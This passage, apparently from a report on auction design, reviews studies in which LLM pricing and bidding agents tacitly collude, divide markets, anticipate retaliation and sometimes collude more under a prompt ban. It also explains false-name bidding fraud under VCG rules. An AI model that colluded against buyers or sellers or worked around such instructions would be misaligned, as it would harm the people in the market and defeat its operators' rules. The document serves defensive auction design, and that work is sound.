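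| What bidders learn | How it helps them compete | How it helps them collude |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they won | They learn what their own bids earn | Slightly, because a long losing streak suggests cheating |
| Minimum bid to win | They learn what every bid would have earned | They can see that somebody bid too high |
| Who won | Hardly at all | They can take turns |
| All bids, with names | They learn how each rival bids | They can identify a cheat and retaliate against it |

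With two bidders, most of these differences disappear. The losing bidder knows who won, and the minimum bid to win is its rival's exact bid. A Q-learner can learn to compete from that number, but a more patient bidder can also use it to detect that its rival has stopped colluding. With ten bidders, the minimum bid to win reveals a high bid but not who made it.

Secrecy also works better in larger groups. Suppose colluders all bid the reserve price and the seller draws lots. With two colluders, one that keeps to the agreement has only a 3% chance of losing five times in a row if the other does too, so it will soon suspect the other of cheating. With ten, it would have to lose 33 times in a row to have equal reason for suspicion.

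The evidence on bidders with memory is mixed. Banchio and Skrzypacz describe simulations by Decarolis and colleagues in which advertisers' programs remembered past play. When the programs had more detailed information, advertisers tended to earn more and the auctioneer less. In Rawat's simulations, letting Q-learners see the last winning bid raised revenue by about 4% when values were constant, but lowered it by about 22% when values varied. Hiding information doesn't always prevent collusion. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) cites work from 2021 showing that tacit collusion can arise even when sellers cannot observe shocks to demand.

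Telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won made some bidding programs competitive, but those programs had far less memory than an LLM bidder with 100 past results in its prompt. With three or more such LLM bidders, a reasonable starting point is to tell each one this minimum privately, without revealing names or other bids. With only two, an auctioneer shouldn't assume that this feedback helps at all.

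Bidders also have to trust the bids that the seller reports. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026) analyses first-price auctions in which the seller adds fake bids to the feedback, which can raise later bids without changing who wins the current auction. An outside audit of the feedback would let honest sellers prove that they aren't doing this.

### Work out the reserve price

A reserve price limits the damage from collusion even when the auctioneer cannot detect it. For example, suppose a second-price auction has a reserve of r and two bidders, each with a value equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1.

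If they compete, there are two ways to make a sale. With probability 2r(1 − r), only one value is above r, and that bidder pays r. With probability (1 − r)², both are above r, and the winner pays the lower value, which averages r + (1 − r)/3. Expected revenue is therefore

2r²(1 − r) + (1 − r)²(r + (1 − r)/3) = 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³

If the two bidders form a ring, only one of them bids, and it pays the reserve price r whenever the higher of their two values is at least r. Expected revenue is then r(1 − r²).

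| Reserve | Revenue if they compete | Revenue from a ring | Chance of no sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 25% |
| 0.577 | 0.410 | 0.385 | 33% |

The best reserve is 0.5 against competing bidders and 0.577 against a ring. If the seller thinks the two cases are equally likely, the best reserve is 0.547. Choosing among these three affects revenue far less than choosing whether to have a reserve at all. The ring figures also apply to two tacit colluders who each bid the reserve, r, whenever their value is at least r, though the item then sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

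When all the bidders collude, the reserve is in effect a posted price, and the best reserve rises with the number of bidders. It is 0.63 for three bidders, 0.70 for five and 0.79 for ten. When the bidders compete, the best reserve is 0.5 however many there are.

This assumes that the seller knows the range of values. If the seller estimates it from past bids, collusion that lowered those bids will also lower the reserve. In a first-price auction without a reserve, two competing bidders bid half their values, so the seller might double past bids to estimate values. If the bidders have been bidding a third of their values, the seller will conclude that values go up to only 0.67 instead of 1, and set a reserve of 0.33. A ring then pays 0.296 on average instead of 0.375. Resale prices, or costs in procurement, are a safer basis for the estimate than past bids.

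Software bidders don't always react to a reserve as theory predicts. In Rawat's simulations with Q-learners and constant values, a reserve of 0.5 raised revenue by about 11% when bidders couldn't see the last winning bid, and by less than 1% when they could. With Thompson sampling, a reserve of 0.3 lowered revenue. With LinUCB, the same reserve raised revenue with two bidders and lowered it with four. Programs that keep trying bids below the reserve leave items unsold, which may partly explain the lower revenue.

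### Publish the reserve, hide it or draw it at random

A public reserve can become a focal point, a number that bidders settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. Bidders who collude tacitly want to make the lowest bid that can win, and when the reserve is public they know exactly what that bid is.

Q-learners show a mechanical version of this. When *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* gave them extra bids that could never win, they settled more often on the lowest bid that could. The extra bids make a low bid more likely to win while both programs are still trying bids at random, so the programs are more likely to learn that it is profitable. Bids below a reserve of 0.2 had the same effect.

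LLM agents may start from a stated limit without any such search. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) repeated the pricing game of Fish and colleagues with GPT-6-Luna. In three of five markets, both sellers' prices settled in a band around the monopoly price. When the experimenters then replaced one seller with a fresh agent, both prices were in that band in only 9 of the next 30 periods, compared with all 30 when both sellers stayed. Buyers would not have gained from this, because the new agents opened near the price ceiling in their prompt, which was above the monopoly price. An agent that treats a ceiling as a suggested price might treat a reserve the same way.

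The seller can keep the reserve price secret, but a fixed reserve won't stay secret from repeat bidders, who can lower their bids until the seller refuses. If the seller reports the minimum bid to win after an unsold auction, bidders learn the reserve immediately. To keep it secret, the seller would have to draw a new reserve for each auction.

Drawing the reserve at random from a narrow range reduces revenue only slightly. Suppose the seller draws it from between 0.4 and 0.6 and the two-member ring knows the range. In a second-price auction, the ring's designated winner still bids its full value, and average revenue falls from 0.375 to 0.370. In a first-price auction, the ring bids lower and risks having its bid refused, which reduces revenue to 0.360. The random reserve protects only against bidders who would have used a public reserve to coordinate, and an organised ring can coordinate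 without one.

Drawing a secret reserve from a wide range costs the seller more. In one simulation in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, two Q-learners faced an extra bid drawn at random from 0 to 1. They would have earned most by bidding 0.5 each, but usually ended up bidding 0.60 or 0.65. A secret reserve drawn from the same range would look the same to them. The seller would then sell about 60% to 65% of the time and earn between 0.36 and 0.42 on average, compared with the 0.24 it earned from these bidders without a reserve. But both bidders always valued the item at 1, so with a public reserve of 0.5 the seller would have sold every time and earned at least 0.5.

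For LLM bidders, the sensible default is a public, well-estimated reserve price. If bids cluster at that price, a secret reserve drawn at random from a narrow range is worth trying. The seller should give each secret reserve to a third party before bidding opens, so that the seller can't invent one after seeing the bids.

### Lots that bidders can share out

Suppose a seller offers two identical lots at once, each worth 10 to both Ada and Ben. If Ada bids only on the first and Ben only on the second, both win at the reserve price. Neither has to wait for a turn, and each sees immediately if the other breaks the arrangement. Let d be the value of next round's profit relative to this round's. Taking turns on one lot per round works only if d is at least 0.62, while sharing two lots in every round requires a d of only 0.5.

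In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents divide markets like this. Two copies of the same model ran competing firms that could each make products A and B. They chose quantities, not bids, and each product's price was 100 minus half its total quantity. In the main setting, one firm could make A for 40 and B for 50 per unit, and the other had the reverse costs. The agents saw up to 15 past rounds and kept notes, but couldn't communicate or see each other's costs.

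In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm was the only seller of one product after 50 rounds. Buyers' gains from trade fell to about 73% of the competitive level. Six models took part, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and many of them divided the markets. Firms also divided the markets when costs were 49 and 50.

Firms specialise somewhat even in the competitive equilibrium, where the cheaper producer of each product sells about 47 units and the other about 27, at a price of 63. If the firms divide the markets completely, the price rises to 70 and each firm's profit rises from about 1,440 to 1,800 per round. A firm could then earn an extra 200 for one round by going back into the other market, but Lin and colleagues report that agents never returned to a market they had left. They take this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation, and one GPT-4.1 agent wrote that it should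 watch for retaliation.

The prompt weakens this conclusion because it included advice that producing little or none of a product could be justified, "especially when marginal costs are high". An agent that left the market where its costs were higher may just have been following that advice. Runs with equal costs are better evidence because the advice doesn't favour either product in them. In one such run, a Claude agent planned to check whether its competitor was "attempting coordination or market division".

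These models are now old. *Institutional AI* (2026) aimed to replicate the result and used the same kind of market to compare ways of preventing collusion. It reports that in the unequal-cost setting, the firm with lower costs took over the market for its product in all 10 of the original runs. None of these markets was an auction. The closest auction evidence is a result from Banchio and Mantegazza, cited by Fish and colleagues, in which Q-learners divided the items in a multi-item auction.

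An auctioneer can make it harder for bidders to share the lots by offering fewer lots than there are bidders, or an odd number to two bidders. It should be careful with rules that limit each bidder to one lot. These help small firms, but with five bidders and five lots, every bidder can win a lot at the reserve price. *Sticky Collusion* identifies this problem in the market that Agrawal and colleagues used, where each seller had one lot per round and no seller could gain by undercutting.

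### Larger, rarer and less regular contracts

Auction designers often recommend fewer, larger sales because frequent small ones let bidders retaliate quickly against a rival who breaks a tacit agreement. Bidders' impatience is a weak reason for this, since they discount delayed retaliation only slightly. If retaliation takes k rounds, n bidders can sustain tacit collusion when dᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n, where d is the value of next round's profit relative to this round's. For firms that value next year's profit at 90% of this year's, retaliation would have to take more than 6.6 years to deter two bidders from colluding, 2.1 years for five and one year for ten, so moving from weekly to monthly sales changes very little.

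Holding sales less often does more to slow learning. *Sticky Collusion* reports that collusion took 13, 21 and 23 periods to form in the three markets where it emerged. That would be less than a month if auctions were daily, but more than a decade if they were annual. Agents could still start out inclined to bid low, or bring notes from another market.

An unusually large contract can also break up an arrangement. Suppose today's contract is worth m times the usual one. A cheat takes the whole gain instead of 1/n of it, and loses its share of all later gains. Cheating pays if

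m > d/((n − 1)(1 − d))

With d at 0.9, the contract has to be more than 9 times the usual size to tempt one of two bidders, but only 2.25 times the usual size to tempt one of five. If the auctions are weekly and d is 0.998, the contract has to be about 500 times the usual size to tempt one of two.

Irregular dates do little to prevent collusion. If a one-year gap gives a d of 0.9, equally likely gaps of six and eighteen months give an average of 0.901. Bidders can also take turns by counting contracts instead of watching the calendar. Irregular dates burden small firms, which can't keep staff and money idle until the next contract appears.

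Bundling lots into one contract stops bidders from dividing them among themselves, but it can also shut out small firms. Suppose there are two lots. Two large firms want both, and each lot also attracts one small firm that can't handle the other. Each firm's value for a lot is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the seller uses second-price rules with no reserve. The table shows the seller's average revenue from both lots.

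| | Large firms compete | Large firms collude |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate lots | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| One bundle, without the small firms | 0.77 | 0 |

If the large firms collude over separate lots, each still has to beat a small firm, whereas they can take turns winning a bundle without facing any other competition. Bundling helps only when there are no small firms to exclude. With just the two large firms competing, it raises revenue from 0.67 to 0.77.

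Larger and rarer contracts have a similar drawback. Small firms may lack the credit or staff to take them on, and a firm that loses may have no work until the next auction. If it leaves the market, the next auction has one fewer bidder and tacit collusion becomes easier. Before merging contracts, a buyer or seller should find out which of its current bidders could still bid.

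## Decide who may bid: numbers, models, identities and instructions

Software makes it easy to add bidders to an auction. But four agents owned by one company aren't four competitors, and agents that run on the same model may compete less than expected. An auctioneer has to decide which bidders count as separate and what to require of the agents it admits. Most of the evidence comes from pricing games and applies only roughly to auctions, because in an auction for one item the best bidder wins the whole item.

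### How many bidders are enough

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varied the number of sellers in the pricing game that Fish and colleagues used. All the sellers were copies of DeepSeek-R1 instructed to value future profit, and each group size had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. Prices settled 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% above with three and 11% above with four. With five sellers, prices never settled and ended about 3% above the competitive level.

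These percentages make larger groups look more competitive than they were, because all of them use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. The table shows the results recalculated with the same demand formula.

| Sellers | Price reached | Rise over 1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Rise over that price | Share of the way to the monopoly price |
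|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 26% |

The figure for five sellers is the lowest price in the final period, so their average price was even higher. Collusion did weaken with more than three sellers, and it took longer to form as sellers were added: 195 periods with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four. The peak at three may be partly due to chance, because the monopoly price for three sellers is exactly 2.00, an easy number for agents to settle on.

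Four sellers aren't always enough to weaken collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran the game with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 made 79% of the extra profit a monopolist could have made, and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 72%.

An extra seller can lower prices even if it sets its own at random. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, added a third seller that priced randomly around 1.47 to a market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. The agents' average price fell from 1.73 to 1.33, below the competitive level of about 1.38 for a market with such a seller. In the fragility experiment, by contrast, a third patient LLM seller raised prices. The comparison is loose because the models differed and Garra had only seven runs per condition, but it suggests that a new seller helps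 most when it doesn't join the others in keeping prices high.

### Whether a mix of models helps

Agents that reason differently might find it harder to settle on a collusive price. In the fragility experiment, prices never settled when an LLM agent faced a Q-learning program, and ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Prices were 10% above it when one LLM agent cared about future profit and the other didn't, and 7% above it when only one could see its rival's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one from the same family hardly helped, as prices still rose by 21%. The larger model set a price and the smaller one learned to follow.

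Lee tested mixtures of models from different companies, which an auctioneer is more likely to meet. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The index in the table is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits.

| Four sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
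| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. The market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market, while Gemini and Claude together were more collusive than either alone. (The low index for four GPT-5 nano sellers doesn't mean they competed. They drifted so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that they lost customers.)

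The models' opening prices explain much of this. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices quickly and then nearly stopped reacting after about 30 periods, so market prices tended to stay at the level they had reached by then. When Gemini was in the market, that level was usually high.

That mechanism may not work in an auction. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers settled at about 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers at about 1.79. Under this demand formula, a six-cent gap gives the cheaper seller about 27% more sales, yet the Gemini sellers kept their higher price. In a reverse auction, the cheaper seller would win every contract, so the Gemini sellers would have to respond or win nothing.

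The closest auction evidence comes from the double auctions of Agrawal and colleagues, where sellers running on GPT-4.1 coordinated and earned more than those running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A group mixing the two models earned the highest total profit, even though prices ended just below the competitive level, perhaps because it completed more trades. In *Institutional AI*, where two firms chose quantities of two products, pairs running models from different companies divided the market about as much as pairs running the same model.

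An auctioneer therefore shouldn't treat a variety of models as a substitute for another bidder. Variety may help when no two bidders use the same model, but the evidence for that comes from only one combination of four cheap models.

### Rivals that share a model

Two bidders that use the same model may act alike without any contact. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that two deployments of one model bid more alike than two different models do.

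*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) gives a theoretical model of how this could raise prices. Two sellers each ask the same LLM whether to set a high or a low price, and they follow its advice. Suppose each earns 3 if both set the high price and 2 if both set the low price. If they differ, the seller with the low price earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5, so a seller that considered only today's profit would always set the low price.

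Say the LLM leans towards high prices half the time and towards low prices the other half, and each seller gets advice that matches the current leaning 90% of the time. If one seller gets the advice "high", the probability that its rival does too is

(0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / 0.5 = 0.82

Sellers with the advice "high" therefore earn 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 1.5 = 2.73 on average, and sellers with the advice "low" earn 2.27. If the two sellers' advice were unrelated, the averages would be 2.25 for "high" and 2.75 for "low", so low prices would look better.

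The LLM's provider then retrains it on both sellers' results. High prices seem to have paid off, so the LLM leans towards them more often. Cao and Hu show that this can happen only if the advice matches the leaning often enough. Let ρ be the probability of a match, and let 2r be what each seller earns when both go high, so r is 1.5 here. The threshold is

ρ = (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2

With these payoffs, the LLM always ends up recommending low prices if ρ is below 0.79. If ρ is 0.9, an LLM that starts out leaning towards high prices more than about 8% of the time ends up leaning towards them about 92% of the time. Companies often lower the sampling temperature to get consistent answers, which raises ρ. If the LLM starts above that 8% level, retraining it rarely and on large batches of data also makes the drift towards high prices more reliable.

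This result is theoretical and depends on sellers following the LLM's advice. A seller that was advised "high" but went low would earn 3.23 on average instead of 2.73, so one that experimented would soon stop following the advice. The provider also has to learn from both sellers' results. Cao and Hu argue that it could do so without seeing profit figures, because customers keep using only the advice that works.

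An auctioneer can address that last step by refusing agents whose vendor trains on the combined bids or results of rival bidders. Banning rivals from sharing a model would be much harder. Cao and Hu cite OpenAI's figure that 92% of Fortune 500 companies use its products, so a ban could exclude many bidders or push them to models that bid worse. It also might not make the bids independent, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text and developers sometimes train one model to imitate another. If most bidders share a model, a more practical response is to set the reserve price nearer the level that works best against colluding bidders.

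### One party under several names

Two bidders that share a model are somewhat alike. A single bidder can also pose as two by using a false name. In a single-item auction under standard second-price rules, an extra name gains its owner nothing and may raise the price it pays. When several items are for sale, using false names can be very profitable. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara called this a "new fraud in Internet auctions" in the title of a 2004 paper.

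Suppose a seller offers two items under VCG rules, so each winner pays for what its presence costs the others. Ben offers 2 for the pair and nothing for a single item. The pair is worth only 1 to Ada. If she bids honestly, Ben wins and pays 1. Instead she registers as two companies, Acorn and Birch:

| Bidder | Bid | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acorn (Ada) | 2 for the first item | Wins | 0 |
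| Birch (Ada) | 2 for the second item | Wins | 0 |
| Ben | 2 for the pair | Loses | 0 |

Acorn and Birch win because their bids add up to 4. Without Acorn, the other bidders could get at most 2, either from Ben taking the pair or from Birch taking one item. With Acorn, they still get 2, from Birch. Acorn therefore pays 2 − 2 = 0, and so does Birch by the same reasoning. The seller loses 1, and Ada gets both items for nothing, although she values them half as much as Ben does.

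The trick can also backfire. If Cleo bids 1.8 for the first item alone, Acorn has to pay 1.8, and Ada loses 0.8 on a pair worth 1 to her. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) gives examples of both outcomes and notes that false identities are much easier to create online than in an auction house. LLM agents could make the fraud easier still, because each false bidder can have its own instructions and notes and needn't bid like the others.

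Some auction rules make false names useless, but they can waste a lot of value. According to *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023), no such auction for combinations of items is always efficient. Under mild assumptions, in the worst case, such an auction with m different items achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the possible value, which is two-thirds for two items and one-fifth for nine. Checking identities is usually better than accepting that loss.

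### Deposits, ownership and disclosure

A refundable deposit deters false names only if the auctioneer has a fair chance of catching them. Suppose it detects Ada's two companies with probability q, cancels her purchase and keeps both deposits, which total D. She gains 1 if she gets away with it, so she is deterred when

q × D ≥ (1 − q) × 1

If the chance of detection is 10%, the deposits must total at least 9, though the items are worth only 1 to Ada and 2 to Ben. If the chance is 50%, a total of 1 is enough. An entry fee works without detection, but it must be 0.5 per name to remove Ada's gain, which would take half of the profit of 1 that Ben makes in the honest auction.

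Better ownership checks raise q, which allows smaller deposits. The auctioneer should ask who ultimately owns each bidder, who pays for its purchases and who can change its agent's instructions. Two companies with different owners may still be effectively one bidder if the same person writes both sets of instructions. *Institutional AI* mentions proposals to give every agent a permanent cryptographic identity. This would let an auctioneer recognise an agent it had banned, but ownership checks would still be needed because one owner can hold twenty identities.

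Each bidder should also tell the auctioneer:

- the model and version its agent uses
- who operates the agent, and whether that operator also works for a rival
- whether the vendor stores or trains on its bids.

If the auctioneer asks bidders which model they use, it should probably keep the answers private. A bidder that learns its rival uses the same model could ask its own copy what the rival is likely to do. False answers are hard to catch, because a bidder can name one model and use another. The auctioneer could ask the model's vendor to confirm each answer, and keep the bidder's deposit if the answer turns out to be false.

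The auctioneer should also keep agents separate after admitting them. In Agrawal and colleagues' double auctions, sellers that could exchange messages asked for higher prices, so the bidding system shouldn't let agents message each other. A vendor that serves several bidders should keep their values, notes and bidding histories in separate accounts (advertising agencies shared by several advertisers raise the same problem). Separation blocks explicit collusion through the auctioneer's system, but it doesn't stop agents from colluding elsewhere or reacting to each other's bids.

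### Telling agents not to collude

The easiest rule to adopt is to require every bidder to forbid collusion in its agent's prompt. Three experiments tested this kind of instruction in markets with two sellers, and two of the experiments also tested financial penalties.

| Experiment | Measure | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Institutional AI* | Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
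| Garra | Collusion index | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | Average price (competitive level 1.47) | 2.31 | 1.04 | Not tested |

*Institutional AI*, from January 2026, used 90 runs per condition, covering three models and the three possible pairs of them. It measured collusion by how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product. A written ban on collusion made little difference on average. Grok-4 Fast divided the market less under the ban, but GPT-5 Mini divided it more.

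Garra's September 2026 experiment used prices instead. When the prompt warned sellers that somebody was monitoring the market, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs. With other instructions that mentioned undercutting, prices were already slightly below that level, and the warning raised them a little.

In the fragility experiment, a simple instruction to avoid collusion brought GPT-5-mini agents' prices from well above the monopoly level almost down to their cost of 1.00. In *Institutional AI*, the same model became more collusive under the ban. The results may differ because an agent that sets a price can easily read "don't collude" as an instruction to cut it, while an agent that chooses quantities of two products may see leaving one to its rival as ordinary specialisation.

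Models aren't reliable judges of whether they are colluding, either. About half of Lee's all-DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price and half settled higher, but the agents described both as tacit collusion. So a rule that relies on agents recognising collusion will miss some of it and may stop harmless behaviour.

Bidders have a reason to remove even a rule that works. At a price of 1.04, each seller earns about a tenth of the profit it would make at the competitive price, so its owner would want to delete the instruction or add others that weaken it. According to the fragility study, checking which prompt a firm actually uses seems impractical at present. A bidder could also keep the ban and tune the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that optimising prompts made tacit collusion more stable.

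### Penalties that agents can't ignore

Penalties did better in both experiments that tried them. In *Institutional AI*, software checked the quantities in every round. It first issued a warning, and could then take 35%, 75% or all of a firm's profit for the round and suspend repeat offenders for five rounds. The firms' prompts listed their current status and the possible penalties.

Garra's unannounced penalty lowered the average price from 1.73 to 1.51. The software deducted an amount that grew with the chance of detection and the seller's accumulated overcharging, and the agents saw only their lower profits. So agents may respond to penalties they can't identify. A real auctioneer should still publish its rules so that honest bidders can follow them and appeal.

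The results of *Institutional AI* make penalties look more effective than they were. The paper triggered penalties with the same kinds of measures that it used to score collusion, so agents could improve their score by avoiding the trigger. Total profit fell by 16%, but part of that was fines, which don't lower prices for buyers. The penalties also didn't deter firms from the start, since 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or other sanction.

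Both experiments also had an advantage that auctioneers lack. The experimenters knew the firms' costs and could calculate the competitive outcome.

Under the condition in *Institutional AI*, a penalty deters collusion if its probability times its size is at least the gain from colluding. In a second-price auction with no reserve and three bidders whose values can fall anywhere from 0 to 12, each bidder gains an average of 2 per auction if all three collude. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 40. But an honest bidder earns an average of 1 per auction, so if the auctioneer wrongly penalises honest bidders 1% of the time, a penalty of 40 costs them an average of 0.4 per auction, or 40% of their profit.

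Large automatic fines based on bids alone would therefore drive honest bidders away. Penalties suit breaches that the auctioneer can prove, such as naming a false owner, hiding an operator or messaging a rival. When bids look suspicious, it is safer to warn the bidder and ask for an explanation, regardless of how antitrust law treats tacit collusion.

### Certification, privacy and entry

An auctioneer could instead admit only agents that have passed a test. Lee found that Gemini and Claude colluded more with each other than with copies of themselves, so testing each model only against copies of itself would have missed the worst combination. The test should cover the mixtures of models likely to appear in the auction, with the bidders' actual instructions and memory settings. A pass should expire when the bidder changes any of these or the vendor updates the model. For a small sale, this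 testing could easily cost more than the collusion it prevents.

Certification and prompt checks also expose private information. Ada's prompt contains her value for the item, 10. A seller that read it before the auction could set a reserve of 9.99 and take nearly all her profit. An independent inspector should therefore hold the prompts and logs and tell the seller only whether the agent passed. Some bidders will still refuse inspection because their prompts contain trade secrets or customers' data, and *Institutional AI* notes that privacy law can limit central logging.

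Losing one bidder this way can cost the seller more than the risk of collusion. Suppose four bidders have independent values drawn uniformly from 0 to 12. In a second-price auction without a reserve, the winner pays 7.2 on average if all four compete and 6 if only three do. If collusion by all four would cut the price to zero, a check that prevents it but drives one bidder away is worthwhile only when the chance of collusion is above one in six.

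With a good reserve price, that check is never worthwhile in this example. At a reserve of 8.02, the four bidders pay 6.42 on average even if they all collude, and 7.03 if they compete. Three honest bidders pay at most 6.38 on average, whatever reserve the seller chooses. The calculation assumes that the seller knows the range of values, which sellers often don't. It is still a reason to prefer checks that are easy for an honest bidder, such as naming its owner and operator, over weeks of testing.

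## Advertising auctions

Software took over the bidding in advertising auctions well before LLMs arrived, and developers are now adding language models to that software. The published results on these additions come from simulations. Sellers of ads have better evidence about the older problem of agencies bidding for several rival advertisers at once. Advertisers have reason to worry about platforms that both run the auction and choose the bids.

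### How a website sells an ad

An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. A typical sale works like this:

1. A shoe company gives its bidding software a daily budget and a goal, such as getting as many sales as possible for at most $40 of advertising each.
2. Someone opens a web page, and the site offers the impression to bidders.
3. The software estimates what the impression is worth. With a 2% chance of a sale that earns $50, it is worth $1.
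4. The software applies its current multiplier, say 0.8, and bids 80 cents.
5. The auction picks a winner within milliseconds, and the ad appears.

Bidding software bids on every impression but changes its bid multiplier much less often, for example every 30 minutes, according to *LBM* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a public benchmark from Alibaba that divides a bidding period of about 5 million impressions into 48 intervals. Each multiplier therefore affects about 100,000 auctions, and a language model has plenty of time to choose it.

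The bidding software often belongs to the platform that sells the ads. In 2023, over 80% of Google's advertisers, accounting for 60% of spending, used its automated bidding, according to *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2024).

### From second-price to first-price

Search advertising started with first-price rules in the late 1990s. Advertisers kept outbidding each other by a cent until one gave up and dropped to a low bid, and then the climb began again. Google adopted the generalised second-price (GSP) auction in 2002. In a GSP auction, the highest bidder gets the top slot, the next gets the second slot, and so on. Each pays the bid of the advertiser one place below for every click. (In practice, Google also weights bids by a quality score.)

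Unlike in a second-price auction for a single item, bidding your true value isn't always best in a generalized second-price (GSP) auction. Suppose the top slot gets 4 clicks an hour and the second gets 2, and a click is worth 10 to Ada, 8 to Ben and 5 to Cleo. If all three bid their values, Ada gets the top slot, pays 8 per click and earns 4 × (10 − 8) = 8 an hour. If she bids 7 instead, she gets the second slot, pays 5 per click and earns 2 × (10 − 5) = 10 an hour.

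GSP auctions have many equilibria. Researchers usually compare bids with the equilibrium in which Ben bids just enough that he would be equally happy with his own slot at his own price or Ada's slot at Ada's price. Here he bids 6.50, and the platform earns 36 an hour. It would earn the same from truthful bids in a VCG auction, which Facebook has used for some of its ads.

Exchanges for display ads, the kind on news sites and in apps, moved from second-price to first-price auctions. Second-price auctions worked badly once websites began offering the same impression on several exchanges at once. If one exchange has bids of 10 and 4 and another has bids of 6 and 5, the first passes on a price of 4 and the second a price of 5, so the advertiser who bid 10 loses. First-price auctions avoid this problem. Google switched its display exchange in 2019 and began telling bidders the minimum bid to win.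 It still sells search ads in GSP auctions.

### Rivals that meet thousands of times a day

Advertising auctions bring the same bidders together more often than any other auction, so bidders' impatience does nothing to stop tacit collusion. Learning to collude wouldn't take long either. If the LLM sellers that colluded in *Sticky Collusion* had made one decision every half hour, they would have started colluding within 12 hours.

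Several features of the market work against collusion:

- **Many bidders.** A popular keyword can attract dozens of advertisers. Narrow targeting reduces this protection, because only two or three of them may want a particular user.
- **Changing values.** If Ada wins fewer impressions this hour, Ben may have broken a tacit arrangement, or this hour's users may simply have been worth more to him.
- **Budgets.** In a first-price auction, punishing a rival means paying high prices for impressions, and the money may run out by noon. Budgets can also help bidders avoid each other, for example if one spends in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

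Budgets protect the seller less in a GSP auction, where a bidder can punish a rival at almost no cost to himself. If Ben raises his bid from 6.50 to 9.90, Ada's price rises to 9.90 and her profit almost disappears, while Ben still pays Cleo's bid of 5. His only risk is that Ada lowers her bid below his, so that he wins the top slot at a loss.

Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*, simulated repeated GSP auctions with two kinds of bidding software. Their Q-learning programs stored the last round's bids. Their neural-network programs also had the auction rules and could calculate what each alternative bid would have earned. With two bidders, the Q-learning programs paid 35% less than the benchmark, but with five they paid 2% more. Adding a sixth bidder that bid at random raised revenue from 98 to 125.

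Fear of retaliation does not explain all of the low bids. The neural-network programs optimized only for the current auction, yet with five bidders they paid 5% less than the benchmark. All of those runs ended in an equilibrium of the single auction, but one that is worse for the seller. Q-learning programs that ignored the future also paid slightly less than patient ones. An advertiser that pays less than the benchmark in a GSP auction may therefore be bidding competitively.

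### One agency, several rivals

Most advertisers bid through intermediaries, and two rivals may use the same agency. The agency can then save its clients money without keeping anyone out of the auction. In one auction that Decarolis and colleagues simulated, five advertisers compete for four slots. The table shows the theoretical bids when everyone bids separately and when one agency bids for two of the advertisers, Ada and Cleo.

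| Advertiser | Value per click | Clicks won | Bid, all separate | Bid, with the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 20 | Highest | Highest |
| Ben | 4 | 10 | 3.15 | 2.90 |
| Cleo | 3 | 5 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Dan | 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Eve | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agency lowers Cleo's bid to 1.80, which is still enough to keep her slot. Ben now pays 1.80 instead of 2.30 for the second slot, so the top slot is less attractive to him and he bids less for it. This lowers Ada's price from 3.15 to 2.90. The platform's revenue falls from 96 to 86. Ada and Ben each save 5, although Ben isn't a client of the agency.

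The simulated programs only partly learned this. In five of the auctions, the simulations combined the advertisers with the highest and third-highest values into one agency:

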